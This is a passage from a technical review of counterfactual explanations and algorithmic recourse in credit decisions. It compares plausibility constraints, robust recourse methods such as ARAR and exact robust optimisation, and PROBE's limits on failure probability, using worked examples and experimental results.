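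Density also reflects past decisions about whom to include. Kothari and colleagues point out that lenders learn whether people repay only by lending to them, and that about 26 million people in the United States are "credit invisibles", whose creditworthiness is unknown. Suppose two kinds of applicant are equally common and repay equally often, but the bank has lent to the first kind ten times as often. The first kind's profile is then ten times as dense among recorded repayers. If the density threshold fell between the two, recommendations would direct refused applicants towards the first profile, and the bank would learn little more about the second.

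A defender of the constraint can reply that predictions based on little data are unreliable, regardless of why the data are missing, and that a borrower who defaults does not benefit from having received the loan. This reply is sound for the individual applicant, but the group remains excluded, because only lending to its members would produce the missing records.

### The price of realism

Adding a plausibility constraint can never bring the nearest permitted profile closer. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) found in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that closeness and plausibility tended to conflict across their benchmarks, so the more realistic methods generally asked for larger changes. PPCEF found closer approved profiles than Wachter and colleagues' method on the Law dataset, but this is consistent with the trade-off because other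 methods found even closer ones.

Defenders of the requirement can partly answer the objection that plausible recommendations are further away, because distance is only a proxy for effort. In the income example, the plausible recommendation is 42 per cent further away but requires only saving, whereas the nearer one also requires a higher income. Some applicants would find the longer change easier, but others could get a pay rise and have nothing left to save. The same density threshold applies to both groups.

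These arguments support using a modest density threshold to check how much evidence there is for an approval, but not using density in place of explicit constraints on what the person can do.

### Explaining a decision and advising a person

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it and change it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that these aims can conflict. They imagine a bank refusing a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. In the closest counterfactual, the applicant is 5 to 10 years younger and gets the loan. In another, the applicant gets it by having $50,000 less debt and earning $20,000 more a year. The second can serve as advice, but it leaves out the main reason for the refusal, which is a possible ground for contesting the decision.

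Here the younger profile may be common, so actionability rules it out but density does not. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's reasoning also extends to unrealistic profiles. If a model treats impossible combinations of features as possible, they consider it legitimate for an explanation to include them, because the aim is to understand the model. *ExSum* (2022) makes a similar point about text, noting that counterfactuals with randomly inserted typos are implausible but can be useful if readers understand what the typos are for.

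Altmeyer and colleagues show how realistic counterfactuals can mislead. They trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a nine into a seven. The classifier was highly confident that all three results were sevens. The image from Wachter and colleagues' method was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, while REVISE, which searches using a separate generative model, produced a much more convincing seven. Someone who saw only the convincing image would not learn that the classifier also classifies as a seven an image that still looks like a nine.

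The closest counterfactual is not automatically the best description of the model either. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the target class. They measured this as the average distance from profiles sampled from the model itself, and measured implausibility as the average distance from real members of the class. Their own method, ECCCo, searches for profiles that the model associates strongly with the target class. These are results on a California housing dataset, where lower is better:

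| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Networks that also model the data: unfaithfulness | Networks that also model the data: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

With ordinary networks, the most faithful counterfactuals were the least realistic. With networks also trained to model the data, ECCCo and REVISE were almost equally faithful, and both were fairly realistic. The faithfulness measure favours ECCCo, which optimises a closely related quantity, but the contrast between the two kinds of network suggests that the conflict between faithfulness and realism depends partly on the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) follows up this idea by generating counterfactuals during training to produce models whose explanations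 are plausible and actionable.

### Closest against plausible in a game

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether people learn more from plausible counterfactuals than from closest ones. They recruited 100 participants online and analysed 74 after quality checks, 40 who received closest counterfactuals and 34 who received plausible ones. Each participant ran a zoo for aliens and had to discover which mix of five plants made the pack grow. A decision tree determined the growth rate. After every second of the 12 feeding rounds, participants saw which choices would have worked better. In the plausible condition, the suggested mix had to appear in the tree's training data.

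The researchers expected the plausible group to do better, but the closest group ended with larger packs. The gap emerged over time (interaction between group and round, p = .017, partial η² = 0.029) and was significant only in the last two rounds, where it was 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly in pack size averaged over all rounds, in decision time, or in how useful they found the feedback. They also did not differ significantly in how many relevant plants they could name, though the plausible group was slightly ahead, with 3.2 correct judgements out of five against 2.9.

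Kuhl and colleagues suggest that newcomers to an invented world have no sense of which plant mixes are likely, so a counterfactual's realism cannot help them. The closest counterfactuals resembled the players' own choices, which may have made them seem more plausible to the players. Narrowly missing a better result may also have motivated players, while larger differences from their own choices may have been harder to process. The researchers did not test these explanations separately, and call for larger follow-up studies because the interaction was small.

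The plausibility condition was also unusual. The full dataset contained every possible plant mix equally often, and the researchers trained the tree on a sample of it. The mixes in the sample were no more realistic than those left out, whereas in lending a profile may be rare because few people can attain it. Every change in the game was also possible, free and independent of the others, and players could try again at once. The result therefore favours the closest counterfactual for learning how a model behaves, but provides little evidence about which profile a loan applicant could reach.

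### Do counterfactuals help people reapply?

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos used a task closer to recourse in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025). Online participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each résumé showed four skills rated from zero to five stars, and participants chose up to four courses, each worth one star. They earned a bonus if the new application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could reapply sooner.

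Every participant received a counterfactual in some tasks and reason codes in others. The counterfactual was the nearest résumé that a logistic regression model would accept, and the reason codes were a ranked list of the three most important skills. In "aligned" tasks, students could complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In "misaligned" tasks, those courses took three semesters, although another successful plan took two. The model had no information about the timetable.

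Two further experiments compared reason codes with a bar chart of each skill's weight and with a pair of counterfactuals. Each analysis included 100 or 102 people. In the table, reason codes come second in each pair, and the number of semesters is for successful applications only.

| Compared with reason codes | Applications accepted | Semesters needed, misaligned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 |
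| Bar chart of weights | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 |

A single counterfactual did not significantly raise the acceptance rate, and in misaligned tasks it delayed students by almost half a semester. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely even when a quicker plan existed. When the timetable fitted, it helped slightly (2.00 semesters against 2.08). Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate but did not remove the delay. About three-quarters of participants still preferred counterfactuals to reason codes.

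The study did not compare plausible with implausible counterfactuals. Its dataset contained every possible résumé, so each recommendation was a profile in the data that the student could reach. Following the recommendation still took some students an extra semester because of a fact missing from the data, which a density constraint would not have supplied. The participants were not the students, and the model was simple, so the effect may be larger or smaller for loans.

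Reason codes can name features that an applicant cannot change. The internship task could not reveal this weakness, because students could improve every skill that the codes named. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons", and lenders commonly pick these with methods that score each feature's contribution to the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes a refused borrower for whom one such method, SHAP, listed four features. The borrower could not change some of them, and changing any of the others alone would not have won approval. Changing monthly income or the number of credit lines could have, but SHAP listed neither.

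## Recourse that survives every deviation within a set

The strictest safeguard against imperfect implementation is to decide in advance which deviations to allow for, and to require that the model approve the person under every one of them:

minimise d(x, x') subject to h(x' + ε) = 1 for every ε in S.

Researchers call S the uncertainty set. It usually contains every deviation up to some length ρ, the radius. If length means straight-line distance, the possible profiles form a disc around the recommended one when there are two features, and a ball when there are more. If length means the largest change in any single feature, they form a box, and each feature can deviate by up to ρ regardless of the others. Any deviation in S that would reverse the favourable decision rules out the recommendation, however unlikely that deviation is, while deviations outside S are ignored.

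### Recourse as a promise

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make the case for this strict requirement. They build on earlier arguments that people can trust recourse only if the decision-maker commits to reversing the decision once they have followed the recommendation. If recourse is a kind of contract, the bank should allow for plausible uncertainty when it writes the recommendation, because honouring the contract later can mean making a risky loan.

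The income example shows how risky that loan could be. In the earlier version with recorded repayments, the chance of repaying follows a cumulative normal curve and is 50 per cent at u = 1. If the bank recommends u = 1 and honours its promise to anyone within 0.3 of that profile, it may have to lend at u = 0.7, where the chance of repaying is 38 per cent. If it recommends u = 1.3 instead, nobody within that distance falls below u = 1, but the applicant has to move 30 per cent further.

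The argument is much weaker for tiny deviations. An applicant who stops at u = 0.999 is almost as likely to repay as one who reaches 1, so the bank could ignore the shortfall and lose almost nothing. Whether recommendations need a safety margin therefore depends on how large the deviations are likely to be.

### Why the cheapest recommendation fails

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that the cheapest recommendation fails under arbitrarily small deviations if three conditions hold:

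1. The cost is a strictly convex function of the recommended change and is lowest when nothing changes.
2. If a person can make a change, they can also make a smaller version of it.
3. Each feature equals some function of the features that cause it, plus a term for everything else. Features that do not affect one another also satisfy this condition.

The proof is short when features do not affect one another. Let θ be the minimum-cost change that leads to approval, so that x' = x + θ.

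1. Suppose the recommendation survived every deviation up to some length ρ, however small.
2. One such deviation is to stop slightly short, at x + (1 − t)θ, where t is a small positive number. By assumption, the model approves this profile.
3. The bank could then have recommended the smaller change (1 − t)θ in the first place. The person can make it, by the second condition, and it costs less, by the first.
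4. This contradicts the assumption that θ was the cheapest change.

The lowest-cost recommendation therefore lies on the decision boundary. If features affect one another, making a smaller change to one can alter others, so the full proof reduces the change in just one feature, which does not influence any of the other features the person is changing.

The first condition is slightly stricter than necessary. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that the usual cost measures satisfy it, but a sum of absolute changes is not strictly convex. The argument still works for that cost because it requires only that scaling a change down lowers its cost. The second condition is a real restriction because some steps are indivisible. If an applicant needs one more point and the only available step is a degree worth one and a half, the lowest-cost recommendation ends half a point above the threshold and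 survives small deviations.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how fragile recommendations are by generating minimum-cost recourse on five datasets: COMPAS, a second dataset on reoffending, the Adult census data, South German credit records and a partly artificial loan dataset. They then used a standard attack, which looks for the smallest change to an input that flips a model's decision. Deviations of between a millionth and a hundredth of a standard deviation were enough to flip it. In the Adult data, a hundredth of a standard deviation in weekly working hours is about seven minutes. Recommendations for linear models were the most fragile, because the recourse search can find the exact minimum-cost profile, while with a neural network it often stops at one slightly above the minimum.

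### The margin a linear model needs

For a linear model the remedy is a fixed margin. Write the score as f(x') = w · x' − b, where w holds the weights of the features. A deviation ε changes the score by w · ε. Among deviations no longer than ρ, the one that lowers the score most points directly against w, and it lowers the score by ρ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The recommendation survives every deviation in the set exactly when

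w · x' − b ≥ ρ‖w‖.

This is the ordinary recourse problem for a bank with a stricter threshold, so any existing method can solve it. In the income example both weights are 1/√2, so ‖w‖ = 1. With a radius of 0.3, the end point moves from u = 1 to u = 1.3. The applicant with average income and savings must raise each by 0.92 standard deviations instead of 0.71.

The margin depends on the shape of the set. If S is a box, the margin uses the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead of the length of w, because every feature can fall short by the full amount at once. The sum is 1.41 in the example, so the end point moves to u = 1.42.

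Everyone needs the same margin, so the required change grows most, proportionally, for people who only just missed approval. The applicant at u = 0 has to move 30 per cent further, while one at u = 0.7 has to move 0.6 instead of 0.3, which is twice as far.

Features that people cannot change also add to the margin. If the score also depended on age, with a weight of 1, the length of w would be 1.41 and the margin 0.42. Applicants would have to make up the difference through income and savings alone.

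### Uncertainty about where the person starts

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues place their uncertainty set around the person's present features rather than the recommended profile. The person may have reported those features wrongly, or the features may change before the person completes the recommended action. A recommendation is robust in this sense if the same action would win approval for every profile in the set.

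The two versions coincide if features do not affect one another and the recommendation is to change a feature by a given amount. Someone who really starts at x + ε and makes the change θ ends at x + ε + θ = x' + ε, so an error in the starting point has the same effect as an error in carrying out the recommendation.

Uncertainty about an applicant's starting point and uncertainty about how exactly they follow a recommendation have different effects if the recommendation names a target instead of an amount to add. If an applicant is told to reach £10,000 in savings, uncertainty about their present savings doesn't matter, but they could still stop at £9,900. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define actions as amounts to add, because a recommendation that set a target for every feature would remove uncertainty about the starting point from the problem.

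The versions also differ if one feature affects another. Suppose the correlation of 0.8 in the income example exists because each extra unit of income adds 0.8 units to savings. If the applicant's income is lower than the bank thought, their savings will be lower too. If a disturbance of length 0.3 affects income and the other influences on savings, the worst case lowers income by 0.26 and savings by 0.36. This reduces u by 0.44, so the recommendation must aim for u = 1.44, compared with 1.3 for a plain disc of radius 0.3 around the recommended profile.

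The same causal link also makes the recommendation easier to carry out. Raising income by 1.13 would raise savings by 0.90 without separate effort, and the two increases together reach u = 1.44. Both calculations depend on how income affects savings, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume is known or can be estimated well.

### When no robust recommendation exists

Robust recourse can be impossible for everyone even if ordinary recourse exists for everyone. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove this with a model that alternates between approval and refusal in narrow stripes. If each stripe is 0.2 wide, nobody is more than 0.2 from approval. But a disc of deviations with radius 0.3 is wider than any stripe, so some deviations end in refusal wherever the recommendation lies.

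Limits on what people can change have the same effect with much simpler models. Suppose an applicant with average income can raise only their savings, and by no more than 1.6. Reaching u = 1 takes 1.41, so ordinary recourse exists, but reaching u = 1.3 takes 1.84, which exceeds the limit. For linear models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that everyone has robust recourse if people can change one feature without limit and that feature affects the score.

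They also note that safety margins place the whole burden on the person seeking recourse. To shift some of it to the decision-maker, they add two penalties when training the model, one for sharp local variation in the score and one for reliance on features that people cannot change. At a radius of 0.1 standard deviations, this increased the share of refused people for whom they found robust recourse by up to 100 per cent. Accuracy fell by up to 3 per cent, but did not fall on three of the five datasets. Training only on changeable features also helped people find recourse, but often made the model's predictions much worse.

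### Searching for the worst deviation

No simple margin formula exists for neural networks. The method that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose for them, which later papers call ARAR, alternates between two searches:

1. Starting from no change at all, use gradient ascent to look for the deviation in the set that does most damage to the person's chance of approval.
2. If the model approves the person even under that deviation, stop and return the current recommendation.
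3. Otherwise, adjust the recommendation to improve the outcome under that deviation while keeping the cost low, and return to the first step. Over time, approval counts for more relative to cost.

The method's weak point is its first step, where gradient ascent can miss the worst deviation. The method then stops too early and returns a recommendation that fails under that deviation.

For linear models, where the margin formula applies, the attack never succeeded within the radius but did succeed just beyond it, so the recommended changes were no larger than necessary. For neural networks, the method worked well at radii of 0.001 and 0.01 standard deviations, but some recommendations failed at 0.1 and 0.5. In the Adult data, 0.1 standard deviations is about 1.2 working hours a week. An ordinary change in someone's schedule could be larger than that, so the method becomes unreliable at deviations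 people are quite likely to experience.

### Making up for setbacks

A single radius treats all features alike. Virgolin and Fracaros (2023), in *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, set a separate range for each feature by hand. In their credit data, savings can end up 10 per cent above or below the intended amount. In their recidivism data, age can rise by up to two years, because courts are slow. In their income data, marital status can change to any other category. They call these choices subjective and expect that domain experts would make better ones. Their "plausibility constraints" are rules about which features a person can change and how, such as that age can only rise. This report calls these actionability constraints.

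Most recommendations change only a few features, so Virgolin and Fracaros treat the features to change separately from those to keep. A setback in a feature to change pushes the person back towards where they started. By the same reasoning as in the fragility theorem, any such setback to the lowest-cost recommendation leads to refusal, but the person can recover by continuing in the same direction. Virgolin and Fracaros therefore look for the recommendation with the lowest total cost, including the cost of making up for the largest setback, and do not require it to survive setbacks.

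Their example is a heart patient who can treat either a vitamin deficiency or high blood pressure. Treating the deficiency takes 3 units of effort, and the largest setback would add 2.5. Treating blood pressure takes 4, and the largest setback would add 1. Ordinary recourse recommends treating the deficiency, whereas their method recommends treating blood pressure because the total effort with the largest setback is 5 instead of 5.5.

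Changes in the features that a recommendation leaves as they are can cause a failure that the applicant cannot reverse. If inflation rises and the bank stops making certain loans, the applicant cannot bring inflation back down. For these features, the largest change is not always the most harmful, so checking the ends of each range is not enough. Virgolin and Fracaros instead sample 64 random changes within the ranges and penalise a recommendation according to the share that end in refusal. This share is an estimate, and they note that a perfect score would not guarantee robustness.

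They wrote a genetic algorithm called CoGS to find recommendations. It starts with 1,000 candidate profiles and, over 100 rounds, swaps feature values between candidates, changes some at random and favours those that gain approval with few, small changes. They tested it on five datasets of 506 to 2,000 cases each, using random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks, then applied 100 random deviations to each recommendation.

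Ordinary recommendations were rarely robust to deviations. With random forests, they roughly matched the robust recommendations in 84 per cent of cases on the house price data, but in only 4 per cent on the income data. When deviations occurred, the total cost of following ordinary recommendations typically rose to 5 to 10 times the original cost, and to more than 100 times on the income data. When no deviations occurred, robust recommendations cost 1 to 7 times as much as ordinary ones.

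The extra cost therefore protects people against deviations that may never happen, and the experiment does not show how often they would, because the researchers imposed them. Allowing for setbacks in the features a person is meant to change worked well on every dataset, but sampling changes in the features meant to stay the same helped little on the credit data.

Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, object that being able to recover from a failed attempt is not enough when people have time for only one. An applicant who needs the loan before a house sale falls through gains little from knowing that the shortfall would be easy to fix.

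### Computing a whole region of approved profiles

Maragno and colleagues return to the strict requirement and solve it exactly. If S is a box, the applicant can receive a range for each feature instead of a single target, for example a salary anywhere between $50,000 and $54,200. Any combination of values within the ranges leads to approval, so the applicant can choose whichever is easiest to reach.

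The difficulty is that S contains infinitely many deviations, and each one adds a constraint. Maragno and colleagues build up the list of constraints gradually:

1. Find the nearest profile that the model approves, ignoring deviations.
2. Find the deviation in S that takes this profile furthest into the refused region.
3. If no deviation leads to refusal, stop. Otherwise, add that deviation to the list.
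4. Find the nearest profile that the model approves under every deviation on the list, and return to the second step.

In the income example with a disc of radius 0.3, the first profile is at u = 1. The worst deviation lowers u by 0.3, so the next profile is at u = 1.3. This profile remains valid under every deviation in the set, so the search ends after one addition to the list.

Unlike ARAR, this method solves both the search for the profile and the search for the worst deviation to optimality. It uses mixed-integer programming, which handles problems that combine continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices. Maragno and colleagues prove that the method finishes in finitely many steps if the features are bounded and the model's score has no sudden jumps. The result is the nearest robust profile, up to a small numerical tolerance.

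ReLU neural networks meet the condition on the score, but decision trees do not, because their scores jump from one region to the next. All refused profiles in a region get the same score, so the search can go on forever, adding deviations that each fail by less than the one before. Maragno and colleagues solve this by replacing the tree's score with one that falls steadily towards the interior of a refused region. This can change decisions only on the boundaries between regions.

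They tested the method on data about banknotes (4 features), diabetes (8) and radar signals from the ionosphere (34), with 20 cases from each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. For a box with a radius of 0.05, the search took less than 0.2 seconds with linear models and 1 to 3 seconds with small neural networks. It took much longer with large ensembles of trees. On the diabetes data, it ran out of time for 13 of the 20 people with a random forest of 100 trees, and for all 20 with 100 gradient-boosted trees. When time runs out, the method still returns a profile and the radius that profile survives, which averaged 0.022 for the boosted trees.

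Maragno and colleagues also compared their exact search with the gradient search of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues on neural networks with one hidden layer, using 10 cases per network. The table gives the share of recommendations that survived every deviation within the radius.

| Data and number of hidden neurons | Gradient search, radius 0.1 | Exact search, radius 0.1 | Gradient search, radius 0.2 | Exact search, radius 0.2 |
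|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes, 50 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Diabetes, 50 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Ionosphere, 10 | 70% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Ionosphere, 50 | 50% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

Each of the 10 cases accounts for 10 percentage points, but the gap at the larger radius is too wide to be due to sampling chance. The exact search missed 20 per cent of the diabetes cases because it ran out of time. The radii are not comparable with those in the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, because here 0.1 means a tenth of a feature's full range, which is usually much more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

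The exact method keeps categorical features fixed, so unlike the hand-set ranges of Virgolin and Fracaros, it cannot allow for a change such as a divorce.

### Choosing the radius

Every guarantee in this section holds only for deviations within the set. Maragno and colleagues suggest that if deviations are Gaussian, one can choose a radius large enough to contain a given share of them. In the income example, where σ = 0.3, a disc of radius 0.3 contains only 39 per cent of deviations. The radius must be 0.73 to contain 95 per cent.

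They warn that this rule is conservative, because many deviations outside the set do no harm. With a radius of 0.73, the applicant must reach u = 1.73, and the chance of refusal is then about 0.7 per cent rather than 5 per cent. The unnecessary margin grows with the number of features. With 34 features and the same noise in each, the set needs a radius of 2.1 to contain 95 per cent of deviations. But only the deviation along w matters in a linear model, so a margin of 0.49 would keep the chance of refusal at 5 per cent for any number of features.

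## Recourse with a limit on the chance of failure

In the income example, a margin of 0.49 keeps the chance of refusal at 5 per cent, though it does not protect the applicant against every deviation. A method that aims for such a limit can accept harmful deviations that rarely happen. But it requires the probability of each deviation, whereas a worst-case method requires only the set of deviations that the recourse must withstand.

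Pawelczyk and colleagues call the chance of refusal the invalidation rate. They define it as the average difference between the decision at the recommended profile and the decision at the implemented one:

Δ(x') = E[h(x') − h(x' + ε)],

where E is the average over the distribution of ε. When the model approves x', this equals the probability that it refuses x' + ε. At a rate of 0 every implemented profile wins approval, and at 0.5 following the recommendation is a coin toss.

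The rate depends on the assumed noise as much as on the profile. With σ = 0.3, a recommendation at u = 1.49 has an invalidation rate of 5 per cent, but if people's deviations have a standard deviation of 0.5 in practice, the rate is 16 per cent. The rate also counts all refusals equally, whether the applicant misses the threshold by five cents or $5,000.

### PROBE's objective

Pawelczyk and colleagues' method, PROBE (Probabilistically Robust Recourse), lets the applicant choose the highest acceptable invalidation rate, r. It adds a term to the usual recourse objective:

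minimise λ₁ · max(0, Δ(x') − r) + λ₂ · ℓ(f(x'), s) + λ₃ · d(x, x').

The new term is a hinge, like PPCEF's penalties, so it does not push the recommendation to be safer than the applicant asked. The other two terms are the cost and the squared loss on the score. PROBE starts at the person's present profile, estimates the invalidation rate there, and takes a gradient step to reduce the objective. It repeats this until the model approves the profile and the estimated rate is at most r. The paper's description requires both conditions, but its pseudocode would end the search as soon as either held, which for a linear model means stopping at the approval line.

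Pawelczyk and colleagues set the target score to s = 0, so the squared loss pulls x' back to the approval line while the hinge pushes it away. They use λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1. In the income example with r = 5 per cent, these weights put the minimum at u = 1.44 even if distance is not penalised, and the invalidation rate there is still 7 per cent. With r = 35 per cent, the hinge is strong enough to reach the target rate. A strict target rate therefore needs a larger λ₁ or a higher target score.

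For logistic regression with straight-line distance, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive the right target score directly:

s = σ‖∇f‖ · Φ⁻¹(1 − r).

Here ∇f is the gradient of the score, which for a linear model is the weight vector w, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the example, r = 5 per cent gives s = 0.49. The method of Wachter and colleagues, aimed at that score, would return the recommendation that PROBE is designed to find. If the model is linear, the requirement amounts to a stricter threshold, as with worst-case recourse.

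### Where the approximation enters

For most models the invalidation rate has no exact formula. The share of sampled deviations that end in refusal can estimate it, but gives a gradient search nothing to follow, because the decision h jumps from 0 to 1. PROBE replaces the rate with an approximate formula, which Pawelczyk and colleagues derive for Gaussian noise in four steps:

1. Approximate the score near x' by a straight line: f(x' + ε) ≈ f(x') + ∇f(x') · ε.
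2. The term ∇f(x') · ε is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian deviations, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖∇f(x')‖.
3. The model refuses the person when this term falls below −f(x').
4. The probability of that is

Δ̃(x') = 1 − Φ( f(x') / (σ‖∇f(x')‖) ).

The fraction is the distance from x' to the approval line, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Only the first step is an approximation. For a linear model that step is exact, so Δ̃ equals the true rate.

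For other models, Δ̃ can be far too low. Suppose a bank approves applicants only when u lies between 1 and 2, so that, as with the applicant who was refused after earning slightly more than recommended, overshooting can lead to refusal. Let the score be 0.5 − |u − 1.5|. At u = 1.493 the formula gives an invalidation rate of 5 per cent, because it accounts only for the nearer edge at u = 1. The true rate is 9.6 per cent, because almost as many applicants overshoot the far edge as fall short of the near one. No profile in this band has a true rate below 9.5 per cent, so PROBE would be wrong to accept one as meeting a 5 per cent target.

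Pawelczyk and colleagues also describe a version that does not need Gaussian noise. It draws K deviations from any chosen distribution and estimates the chance of failure as the share that end in refusal. The average squared error of this estimate is at most 1/(4K), so with 10,000 samples the typical error is at most half a percentage point. To make the estimate usable in a gradient search, they replace the jump in h with a steep S-shaped curve. This brings back an approximation error, which shrinks as the curve gets steeper.

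Decision trees have no gradient, but they allow an exact calculation of the invalidation rate. A tree divides the possible profiles into boxes and gives one decision for each box. Under independent Gaussian noise, the chance of landing in a box is the product of the chances of landing within its limits on each feature. If a tree approves everyone with income and savings both above 0.5, a person aiming for (1, 1) lands above 0.5 on each feature with probability 95.2 per cent and on both with probability 90.7 per cent, so the invalidation rate is 9.3 per cent.

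In a forest, the boxes of all the trees overlap in complicated ways, so Pawelczyk and colleagues train a single tree to imitate the forest and apply the formula to that tree. The resulting rate is exact for the single tree but can be wrong for the forest that makes the decision.

### The price of a lower failure rate

For a linear model, Pawelczyk and colleagues solve the formula for the distance a person must cover to reach a given r:

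‖x' − x‖ = (σ/ω) · (Φ⁻¹(1 − r) − c), with c = f(x) / (σ‖∇f‖).

The constant c is negative for a refused applicant and measures how far below the threshold they start. The factor ω is the cosine of the angle between the recommended change and the gradient. It is 1 when the change is the most direct route to approval and smaller when the person has to take a less direct one.

For the applicant at u = 0, c is −3.33. If both features can change, ω is 1 and the distance is 1 + 0.3 · Φ⁻¹(1 − r). The table compares this distance with the one for a worst-case set that covers 95 per cent of the noise.

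| Requirement | Distance | Actual chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| r = 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| r = 35% | 1.12 | 35% |
| r = 5% | 1.49 | 5% |
| r = 1% | 1.70 | 1% |
| Worst case, 2 features | 1.73 | 0.7% |
| Worst case, 20 features | 2.68 | about 1 in 100 million |

The radius of the worst-case set is 2.4σ with 2 features and 5.6σ with 20, although the 18 extra features do not affect the decision.

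The larger margin does give some protection if the noise estimate is wrong. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the recommendation at 1.73 fails 7 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the one at 1.49.

A limit on the chance of failure can also make recourse possible where a worst-case requirement rules it out. The applicant who can raise only savings, by at most 1.6, cannot reach a profile that survives every deviation within 0.3, so the strict method returns no recommendation. For this applicant ω is 0.71, and raising savings by the full 1.6 gives u = 1.13 and a 33 per cent chance of refusal. A bank could offer that recommendation and state the risk.

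The lower the failure rate, the more distance it takes to reduce it further. In the example, the distance needed per percentage point of reduction is about 0.008 when the rate is near 50 per cent, 0.03 near 5 per cent, and 0.11 near 1 per cent. The rate can never be exactly zero, because Gaussian noise is unbounded.

Pawelczyk and colleagues let the applicant choose r and suggest a low value for people who doubt that they can hit the target precisely. Their main experiments use 35 per cent, which is hard to justify for an applicant with a single attempt. Suppose the applicant wants to maximise the value of the loan times the chance of approval, minus the distance moved. At r = 35 per cent, the recommendation is worth following only if the loan is worth at least 1.72 units of distance. But anyone who values it that much does better by moving far enough to bring r down to 10 per cent or less.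 A high r makes more sense for someone who can easily correct a shortfall and apply again.

### How PROBE performed

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested PROBE on the Adult census data, COMPAS, and Give Me Some Credit, a set of 150,000 borrowers labeled by whether they had financial distress within two years. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with 50 hidden units. They rescaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and set σ² = 0.01, so the standard deviation of the noise is a tenth of each feature's range. For weekly working hours in the Adult data, that is about 10 hours.

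They measured the invalidation rate with 10,000 random deviations per recommendation and the cost as the sum of absolute changes. They compared PROBE with methods including ARAR, the worst-case gradient search, and the method of Wachter and colleagues. Each cell of the table gives the average invalidation rate, then the average cost.

| Data and model | Wachter and colleagues | PROBE, r = 35% | ARAR |
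|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 46%, 0.62 | 34%, 1.56 | 2%, 2.68 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 47%, 0.22 | 28%, 0.63 | 0%, 1.74 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 45%, 0.49 | 24%, 0.60 | 35%, 1.27 |
| Adult, neural network | 50%, 0.30 | 35%, 1.43 | recourse for 3% of people |
| COMPAS, neural network | 46%, 0.20 | 33%, 0.80 | recourse for 2% of people |
| Give Me Some Credit, neural network | 43%, 0.26 | 25%, 0.47 | recourse for 6% of people |

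Ordinary recommendations failed almost half the time, as the theory predicts for profiles on the decision boundary. PROBE kept the average failure rate at or below its target in all six settings and found an approved profile for at least 99 per cent of people. For COMPAS with logistic regression, the paper's appendix gives a failure rate of 33 per cent instead of 28, which is also within the target.

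Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that PROBE's recommendations have a lower cost and are more robust than those of the worst-case methods. On Adult with logistic regression, their cost was 42 per cent lower than that of ARAR's recommendations, but they failed 17 times as often. PROBE was more robust than ARAR only on Give Me Some Credit and with neural networks, where ARAR rarely found a recommendation. Xuan and colleagues also found that ARAR almost never worked with a neural network.

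ARAR's costs in this comparison are probably higher than they need to be to meet its requirement. Pawelczyk and colleagues set its radius to 0.01, the same number as σ², but the standard deviation of the noise is 0.1. If the radius is on the same scale as the features, a recommendation for a linear model needs a margin of only a tenth of a standard deviation. A recommendation with exactly that margin would fail 46 per cent of the time. ARAR's recommendations failed 2 per cent of the time on Adult, so they went about 20 times further past the boundary than the radius required.

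On Adult, PROBE also changed the attributes more than its own formula requires. Lowering the invalidation rate from 46 to 34 per cent takes only 0.03 of straight-line distance if the person moves directly away from the boundary. Spread evenly over Adult's 14 attributes, that would add about 0.12 to the sum of absolute changes. The difference between PROBE and the method of Wachter and colleagues was 0.94. On Give Me Some Credit the difference was 0.11, which is within what the formula allows. Much of the extra change on Adult therefore seems to come from the search, not from the lower failure rate.

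Ahmed and colleagues reran PROBE's experiments for their benchmark and reproduced 26 of 36 figures to within 15 per cent, including the invalidation rate on Adult with logistic regression. The larger discrepancies were in the costs for neural networks and in the standard deviations.

They then ran PROBE under the benchmark's common conditions, with r = 35 per cent and a neural network with two hidden layers. PROBE found an approved profile for 26 per cent of people on Adult, 50 per cent on the credit default data and 68 per cent on COMPAS. The method of Wachter and colleagues found one for 44, 70 and 74 per cent on the same networks, so part of the difficulty is in finding any approved profile on these networks. PROBE took more than 11 minutes for at most 50 people in each of these settings, but less than 30 seconds for linear models. With linear models it also changed every feature, including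 all 51 on Adult, so its recommendations would be hard for a person to follow.

### A bound instead of an estimate

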